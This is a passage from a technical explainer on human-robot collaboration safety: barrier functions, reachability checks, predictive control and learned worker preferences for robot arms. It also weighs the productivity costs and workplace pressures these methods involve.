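The rule is strict enough close to the person but too lenient farther away, where the arm moves faster and takes longer to stop. Reducing α to 1 per second would satisfy the requirement at every distance in the table but would make the arm a third slower.

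*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) offers a more precise solution. It replaces the current distance between the robot and the person with the smallest distance that would occur if the robot started braking now, given how both are moving. The calculation assumes that the person's acceleration towards the robot stays constant while the robot brakes. In practice that acceleration varies, so the method adds a safety margin to cover the difference.

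Distance rules can also leave a robot stuck. If the arm is heading straight for an obstacle, the filter removes the forward motion and leaves no sideways motion to take the arm around it. At the bench, the arm might hover just outside the minimum distance until the worker moved their hand. That would be physically safe, but some people who wore robot arms in the study by Zhou and colleagues disliked such hovering.

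### Plans that must end at rest

In their study of speeding up and slowing down, Lopez and colleagues used a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion, starts to carry it out and then plans again with new measurements. Every plan must end with all joints at rest, so if the controller fails to find an acceptable new plan, the arm can follow the last one to a stop.

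For each moment in the plan, the controller looks for a plane with the person's hand on one side and the whole arm on the other. If it finds one for every moment, with a safety margin between the plane and the arm, the arm will not touch the hand. Unlike the reachability check, this controller can change the arm's path as well as its speed, so the arm can move around a hand instead of waiting for it to move away.

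The guarantee depends on the hand position that a neural network predicts from the last few camera measurements. If the prediction is wrong, the plane is in the wrong place. Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the safety margin is 20 cm and the network predicts that the hand will stay still. If the hand darts towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, it covers 48 cm before the arm has stopped. The plan still brings the arm to rest, but the arm may hit the hand first. Planning again helps only if the new measurement arrives while there is still time to brake.

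The researchers accept that collisions may still happen and rely on the robot's light construction to limit injuries. They cite a 5% probability of serious injury in a collision with such an arm at speeds of up to 2 m/s. The prediction of the worker's movement also covers only the hand, so a worker could lean forward and bring their head towards the arm without the plan changing.

A programmer can measure how far off such predictions tend to be and add a suitable margin. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, describes a method for this called *conformal prediction*. The programmer first runs the predictor on recorded cases with known outcomes. If 95% of the errors are below 12 cm, say, then a 12 cm margin should cover about 95% of future cases.

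This works for any predictor, but only if future cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Recordings of calm workers may not help predict how a startled worker moves, and people may move differently once the robot's behaviour changes. Even if the condition holds, 95% is not enough for a safety limit. If an arm passes the worker 120 times an hour, with one prediction per pass, the prediction error would exceed the margin about six times an hour. The method is better suited to choosing a comfortable path early, with a reachability check to catch the cases it misses.

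### Stepping in early or late

Two filters can both prevent a collision and still produce very different motions. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) compared a distance rule with a look-ahead filter. Both were applied to motions that a robot arm had learned from demonstrations, each represented as a function that gives a velocity for every position. Because the velocity depends only on the position, software can calculate the rest of the motion in advance.

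The look-ahead filter finds the point where this future path comes closest to the obstacle. If the path stays clear, the filter does nothing, even if the arm passes close by. If the path would enter the obstacle, the filter starts to correct it immediately. The distance rule considers only the current distance and direction, so it has no effect until the arm is almost at the obstacle. The obstacle was a fixed sphere with a radius of 5 cm plus a buffer, and the arm did not hit it with either filter:

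| Task | First correction before closest approach, look-ahead | Same, distance rule | Commanded jerk, look-ahead | Same, distance rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a bottle on a shelf | 2.12 s | 0.11 s | 163 m/s³ | 460 m/s³ |
| Pouring | 1.11 s | 0.12 s | 281 m/s³ | 1,104 m/s³ |
| Laying down a plate | 0.86 s | 0.12 s | 85 m/s³ | 92 m/s³ |

An arm that turns away one or two seconds early gives a person time to see that it will miss them. A correction a tenth of a second before the closest approach is too late to reassure them, and might startle them if it is abrupt. This fits the corridor experiments, in which people wanted some warning and felt less safe when a robot swerved late.

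However, Vats and colleagues did not measure comfort, and their obstacle was not a person. An early correction could also puzzle a worker who doesn't see why the arm has changed course. The size of the difference partly depends on the settings, since a larger buffer or a smaller α would make the distance rule take effect sooner. In the plate task, the two filters' commands were about equally jerky.

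The look-ahead filter predicts the robot's motion but treats any obstacle, including a person, as fixed at its current position. It can still react to a moving obstacle because it recalculates at every step. In another test, it steered the arm around a ball that a person moved into its path by hand. However, the mathematical proof does not cover a hand that moves in faster than the arm can respond.

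Because the look-ahead filter intervenes less often, it can also leave people less comfortable. In a simulation where the planned path narrowly missed an obstacle, the distance rule intervened but the filter never did. If the obstacle were a worker's face, the near miss might meet the safety limit and still be unpleasant. To avoid such near misses, the robot would need a larger buffer or a learned preference for more distance.

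### What each check proves

The word "safe" has a different meaning in each of these methods:

| Check | What it can establish | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing the whole trajectory in advance | The motion avoids known obstacles and stays within the robot's limits | Nothing moves in a way the test did not include, and the arm follows the plan |
| Reachability check with a stop in reserve | The arm is at rest before a person can touch it | People stay below the assumed speed, and errors and delays stay within known bounds |
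| Simple distance rule | The distance never falls below the minimum | The arm can change speed at once, and the person does not approach it |
| Predictive control that ends at rest | Every plan includes a stop before contact | The hand stays close enough to its predicted positions |
| Look-ahead filter | The learned motion never enters the obstacle | The obstacle stays where it is, and the learned motion reaches its goal within a known time |

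Wan and colleagues explain that a barrier function can cover every motion that a model of the robot can produce, while a reachability check covers only the plans it has analysed. Both kinds of proof hold only as far as the model and the measurements match reality. They also warn that a neural network trained to approximate a barrier function does not automatically have the same guarantee. Someone has to verify the network separately, and the experiments with one well-known method did not include this step.

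Measurement is probably the weakest point at a real workbench. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, six cameras tracked reflective markers on people 250 times a second. A slower camera would make the arm keep a greater distance, as in the UR5 example. If the delay is too long, the researchers suggest using power and force limiting instead. Their method also stops the arm if the software detects a sensor fault or cannot confirm that it has found everyone nearby. But if a worker's hand is hidden behind a car door and the software doesn't detect that anything is missing, it will calculate the wrong region and approve the motion.

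In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the filter itself and give it a mathematical structure that lets them test it after training. A filter that passes will keep the system within its limits from any safe starting state, whatever command it receives. However, the test applies only to linear systems, in which doubling all the inputs doubles the response, and a robot arm is not linear. The test also needs a model of the system, even though the filter learns without one. Finally, the test assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly, whereas the fast version stops after about ten rounds of calculation.

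Barrier functions and reachability checks usually need a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, which is hard to build from a few demonstrations. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) therefore defines safety as an "execution guarantee" for policies that learn from demonstrations and camera images. This means that a policy reaches its highest possible success rate as long as the robot stays in a region where it can see and recognise its goal. If the robot is about to leave that region, a recovery controller steers it back.

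With a real arm in an uncluttered scene, this raised one policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. The guarantee is therefore only that the robot will do the task as well as the policy can, and it may still fail. The guarantee also assumes that nothing blocks the view of the goal unless the demonstrations included the same obstruction, so a worker reaching across the bench could invalidate it. The region doesn't account for where people are, and a recovery motion could bring the arm closer to someone. The robot would still need a separate check to protect the worker.

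## Combining comfort, safety and productivity

A learned preference can only affect the choice between motions that pass the safety check, so its influence depends on how the distance the worker wants compares with the distance safety requires. In the earlier UR5 example, an arm moving at 0.3 m/s must stay at least 35 cm from a hand that moves at up to 0.8 m/s.

If the worker wants the arm to stay 50 cm away, the preference is stricter than the safety rule, so the robot can follow it by taking the detour or waiting until the worker turns away to fetch a part. If the bench is too cramped for a detour and the part is urgent, the arm can slow down and pass at 40 cm. People may accept a slower arm at a shorter distance, although very slow movement can also make them nervous.

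Leaving more room than the worker wants can save time. If the worker wants about 35 cm and the arm plans to pass at exactly that distance, it has no margin. When the hand drifts 3 cm towards it, the arm has to slow to 0.25 m/s, and with a fixed stop zone it would halt. Planning for 45 cm makes the path slightly longer but avoids many of these interruptions.

If the worker wants the arm to come within 20 cm, it can do so only at 0.03 m/s. To move faster, it has to stay farther away and explain why, such as by saying, "At this speed I have to stay 35 cm from your hand." The same applies if someone has taught the arm to speed up near obstacles, as one participant did in the study by Avaei and colleagues.

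A refusal can also mislead the learning program. Suppose the worker keeps guiding the arm to 20 cm while the safety check holds the robot's own path at 35 cm. With the update rule and constants from the earlier example, each demonstration raises the weight on closeness by about 0.19, and the weight keeps rising because the robot's path can never match the demonstration. After ten demonstrations, closeness could outweigh everything else the worker has taught. To avoid this, the program should compare the robot's path with the closest permitted version of the demonstration.

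### Why safety should not be a term in the score

Suppose a near pass earns 2 points for time saved and 1.5 for matching the worker's preference, but loses 3 for breaking the safety limit. Its total is 0.5, so the planner chooses it over waiting, which scores 0. If the safety limit is a constraint instead of a penalty, the planner rules out the near pass before adding up any points.

Raising the penalty to 4 makes the total −0.5, which solves the problem only until an order is late. If the time saved is then worth 3 points, the total is 0.5 again. A much larger penalty would cover more cases, but Avaei and colleagues found that large penalties began to distort the preferences.

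Adding up closeness over a whole motion creates another problem. Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, use a distance cost that, for a given uncertainty about the person's position, grows with 1/d² at each moment. Compare two paths with ten moments each, counting only one point on the arm and one on the person:

| Path | Distances | Total cost |
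| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 40 cm at all ten moments | 62.5 |
| Mostly distant | 80 cm at nine moments, 15 cm at one | 58.5 |

The second path has the lower cost, although it brings the arm within 15 cm of the person. Requiring a minimum distance of 35 cm would rule it out, leaving the first path.

A weighted sum is better suited to comfort, where people do accept a little less of one thing for more of another. Jain and colleagues' planner combines five penalties, for closeness to the person, positions far from their line of sight, movements that hide the robot's goal, departures from the efficient default path, and jerky motion. These can conflict, since moving the arm away from the person can also take it farther from their line of sight.

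The researchers tested the planner in simulation with recorded human movements. When the person and robot reached for objects far apart, the planner kept the arm more than 20 cm from the person for 95% of its motion, compared with 75% on the default path. When the objects were close together, the figures were 62% and 52%. The arm was still within 20 cm for more than a third of its motion in that case, so the planner can't replace a safety limit. The researchers chose the weights by hand, and nobody rated the motions for comfort. A program that learns from comparisons could choose the weights for each worker.

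### When a strict limit leaves no motion

In the same simulations, another arm slowed down near the person and stopped 6 cm away. Sometimes it could not finish its task because its target was less than 6 cm from the person. Changing the preferences cannot solve this, so the robot has to choose another task or ask the person to move.

Frequent stops are another cost. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* explains how they depend on the size of the field in which a robot must stop if someone enters. A large field allows a high speed, but people keep walking through it on their way elsewhere. A small field causes fewer stops but may force the robot to move slowly, since it has less distance in which to brake. In this invented example, each stop costs 5 seconds:

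| Field | Speed allowed | Stops per hour, busy floor | Time lost per hour | Stops per hour, quiet floor | Time lost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 100% | 60 | 300 s | 20 | 100 s |
| Medium | 95% | 15 | 255 s | 5 | 205 s |
| Small | 80% | 3 | 735 s | 1 | 725 s |

The medium field is best on the busy floor and the large one on the quiet floor, so an engineer needs to know how many people pass by. The researchers recorded this with a camera over several shifts at two factories and then proposed new fields. In one cell, the safety distance shrank from 1.74 m to 1.44 m and still met the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but the data are confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the new fields. A smaller field lets the robot keep moving when people are nearer, which they may find less comfortable.

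An engineer reviewed each proposal before anyone applied it, so a camera error could lead to a poor suggestion but could not directly make the cell unsafe. Even so, the researchers found only two companies willing to take part, and both were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change required a new risk assessment. The same obstacle would arise if every worker's personal settings needed separate approval. Approving a range of settings once and letting workers choose within it would be more practical.

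### Choosing a margin inside the safe range

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) uses a person's answers to tune a safety filter based on a barrier function. The filter has four adjustable numbers. One sets how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, and the other three add caution in case the robot doesn't move exactly as commanded or its camera measures the obstacle's position incorrectly.

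In each round, the robot tries three combinations of these numbers. The person says which results they prefer and labels each one safe or unsafe. The program uses these answers to estimate a score for each combination and how uncertain that score is. It then tries only combinations whose score minus half the uncertainty is above the threshold for "safe". If the threshold is 0, for example, a combination with a score of 0.3 passes when its uncertainty is 0.4 (0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1) but fails when its uncertainty is 0.8 (0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1).

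The researchers tested this on a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. They ran 30 rounds in simulation, where the robot perceived each obstacle 10 cm from its true position, then seven rounds in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. By the end, the robot passed between the obstacles in a way the user liked. In simulation, the settings derived from worst-case calculations were safe but so cautious that the robot made no progress towards its goal.

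The learned settings no longer had the strict guarantee, however, and the simulated robot committed minor safety violations while learning. For one of the terms that allow for camera error, the worst-case calculation gave 0.485, but the program could search only up to 0.05, so the user could never choose the guaranteed settings. The preferred approach rate rose from 3 in simulation to 4 in the laboratory and 5 outdoors. The highest value available was 5, so the user might have chosen even less caution if the range had been wider. This may be acceptable with fixed obstacles, but a robot can't learn which settings are unsafe by trying them on a worker.

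Near people, an engineer could instead approve the least cautious setting in advance, and the program would learn only among stricter ones. With the simple barrier rule and the earlier UR5 figures, an approach rate of 1 per second and a minimum distance of 30 cm met the separation requirement at all the distances compared. Taking that as the approved limit, two personal settings would give these maximum speeds:

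| Setting | At 50 cm | At 70 cm | At 90 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved limit (rate 1, minimum 30 cm) | 0.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Slower approach (rate 0.5, minimum 30 cm) | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| More room (rate 1, minimum 50 cm) | 0 | 0.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s |

Both personal settings stay within the limit at every distance. They allow the same speed at 70 cm, but at shorter distances the first lets the arm keep moving slowly towards the worker, while the second stops it at 50 cm. Comparing the two would show whether the worker cares more about speed or closeness.

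### What slowing down costs

Two studies estimated how much working time is lost when a robot slows down or stops for people. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, recorded a soldering robot and the workers around it while it made ten electric motors on a production line. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024), in *PRO-MIND*, recorded 24 people who worked with an arm that stamped boxes. Both teams replayed their recordings with different safety methods:

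| Study | Method | Extra time compared with no interference from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Stop when anything comes within 20 cm of the table | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues | Stop zones that grow with the arm's speed | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues | Learned 3D monitor that slows or stops the arm | 9% |
| Lagomarsino and colleagues | Slow down according to distance | 28% |
| Lagomarsino and colleagues | Startle limit of Kirschner and colleagues | 7% |
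| Lagomarsino and colleagues | Change the path around the person | 0.3% |

Changing the path took almost no extra time and left the most room. At its closest, the arm averaged 36 cm from the person, compared with 30 cm when it slowed according to distance and 29 cm with the startle limit. But the replay may favour the path-changing arm, because people had worked with that arm and might have moved differently with the others. The path-changing arm also came closer before stopping when a camera judged that the person was paying attention to it. A camera's estimate of attention is a poor reason to relax a safety limit, because someone can look at an arm and still reach into its path.

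The 9% in the factory also depends on which contacts the engineers consider possible. Kim and colleagues treated contact with the face as unlikely because the arm worked below head height. The arm's energy in the slowdown zone was 2.7 times the limit for the face. To meet that limit, it would have to slow to about 43% of its normal speed instead of 70%, which would roughly triple the time lost to slowing over the same stretch of motion. The robot might therefore lose considerably more time at a bench where people lean over their work.

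### Planning tasks to avoid encounters

A robot can recover some of this time by working in one place while the person works in another. Scheduling software by Sandrini and colleagues learns a coefficient for each pair of robot and human tasks. The coefficient is the time the robot's task takes while the person does theirs, divided by the time it normally takes. If a robot task normally takes 10 seconds, 6 of which overlap with the person's task, and the coefficient is 1.5, the overlapping part takes 9 seconds and the whole task takes 13. The software looks for the task order that finishes soonest with these delays included.

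In a test with 15 people, the person took apart a laptop and remote controls while the robot tested a circuit board and sorted batteries. The researchers first ran the process 30 times with random plans to learn the coefficients. They then compared three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Average time | Share of measurements with the person closer than 40 cm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores interference | 181.2 s | 16.0% |
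| Forbids neighbouring tasks at the same time | 173.5 s | 6.8% |
| Uses learned coefficients | 154.6 s | 0.9% |

The learned plan was 15% faster than the one that ignored interference, and people rarely came close to the arm. They were also more satisfied with the learned plan and found the collaboration more fluent. They did not feel significantly safer, perhaps because they already felt safe with every plan. The software also decides when the person does each job, which some workers may dislike.

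In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) let the operator choose the order of their own jobs. The robot packs items into four boxes beside the operator, who presses a button when starting each job. A neural network trained on 90 minutes of recorded work predicts how much the safety system would slow the robot if it moved to each box next. The robot then chooses the box with the smallest predicted slowdown.

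This cut the average task time by 25%, from 24.7 seconds with random choices to 18.6 seconds, when the robot could always use any box. When full boxes stayed in place until all four were full, the reduction was 19%. In the first case, the robot's average speed rose from 60% to 74% of normal, recovering about a third of the speed it had been losing. Choosing the box farthest from the operator's current position was no better than choosing at random, because the operator moved around too much. The method works best when people repeat the same jobs. The reductions are only rough estimates, because each method had a single test of about 25 minutes.

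Scheduling particularly suits workers who want more room than safety requires, since it gives them that room without slowing the arm.

### Does following preferences improve acceptance?

*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested whether people notice and value a robot that follows their preferences. Thirty able-bodied volunteers had robot arms feed them with an empty spoon, put a shoe on their foot and help them into a jacket. Before each task, they chose how fast the robot should move, how much it should talk and one thing specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come.

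Everyone did each task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed the person's choices and the other deliberately did not. In the third, neither did. People were right 72% of the time about which run, if any, had followed their choices, while random guesses would have been right about a third of the time.

Participants also rated how much they agreed that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.02 out of 5 when one of the runs had followed their choices and 3.27 when neither had. Two problems weaken this evidence. When neither run had followed their choices, the statement referred to something that hadn't happened, so a neutral answer made sense. When one had, someone who picked the wrong run and found it more pleasant would still have counted as evidence in favour of preferences. Separate ratings for each run would have avoided both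 problems.

The experiment provides even weaker evidence about acceptability. Participants completed an acceptance questionnaire only once, after all the tasks, so the researchers could not compare acceptance with and without preferences. Participants also had to imagine needing help, and their average intention to use such a robot was 3.02 out of 5. Canal and colleagues call the acceptance results inconclusive.

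A better test at a bench would be to give half the workers their own settings and the other half a colleague's, then ask them all after a few weeks whether they want to keep working with the arm.

### Several people at one robot

Suppose two people work on either side of a robot arm, with 1 m between their hands, and each wants the arm to stay 60 cm away. The arm can't satisfy both. If we ignore its thickness and it moves at 0.3 m/s, safety requires 35 cm on each side, so their preferences can only affect where it passes within the middle 30 cm. If the gap shrinks to 60 cm, no position meets the safety requirement at that speed, but the arm can still pass through the middle at about 0.22 m/s.

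The simplest speed rule is to use the lowest limit requested by anyone nearby. This protects the most cautious person but makes everyone else wait.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose weighing people's reasons instead. Each preference has a starting score between 0 and 1, and arguments for or against it raise or lower that score. If E is the strength of the supporting arguments minus that of the opposing ones, a starting score s becomes:

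s + (1 − s) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

s − s × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

The researchers demonstrate the method with a care robot that mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care. At a workbench, one worker might want the arm to move slowly and another might want it to move fast, with both preferences starting at a score of 0.5. The first worker is holding a delicate part, which is an argument for "slow" with a strength of 0.8. The order is late, which is an argument for "fast" with a strength of 0.4. "Slow" then scores 0.57 and "fast" 0.43. Once the worker puts the part down, the first argument disappears and the scores swap.

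This method lets people see which argument decided the outcome. But whoever sets the strengths has a lot of power. If a manager gives "the order is late" a strength of 0.9, the arm will go fast even while the worker is holding the delicate part. Safety limits should stay outside the calculation, so that no argument can outweigh them.

### Pressure to accept a faster robot

Lagomarsino and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people handed an arm items to sort for recycling. The arm used the fastest possible timing, the smoothest possible timing, or one that the software adjusted to the person's heart rate and movements. The last column assumes that each error spoils one box:

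| Arm's motion | Boxes per minute | Errors per box | Boxes without errors per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest | 2.17 | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| Smoothest | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Adjusted to the person | 1.64 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

On this assumption, the fastest arm produces no more correct boxes than the adjusted one, although a manager who only counted boxes would choose it. People also showed more stress and felt more time pressure with the fastest arm. The smoothest arm frustrated them because it was slow. The adjusted arm also changed its path to leave people more room, so its benefits may not all have come from its timing.

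The software slows the arm when the person seems stressed and speeds it up when they seem relaxed. In a factory, workers who stay calm could therefore get more work. The participants were students and research staff, who risked nothing by saying the arm was too fast. Workers whose employer measures their output might choose a fast setting even though they dislike it, and a learning program would record that choice as their preference.

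The Machinery Regulation includes the principle of avoiding a machine-determined work rate, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a worker chose a setting freely or under pressure. As a precaution, employers could let workers choose a slower setting without a supervisor's approval and keep individual settings out of performance reviews. They would also have to plan output for the slower settings, or workers would still have a reason not to use them.
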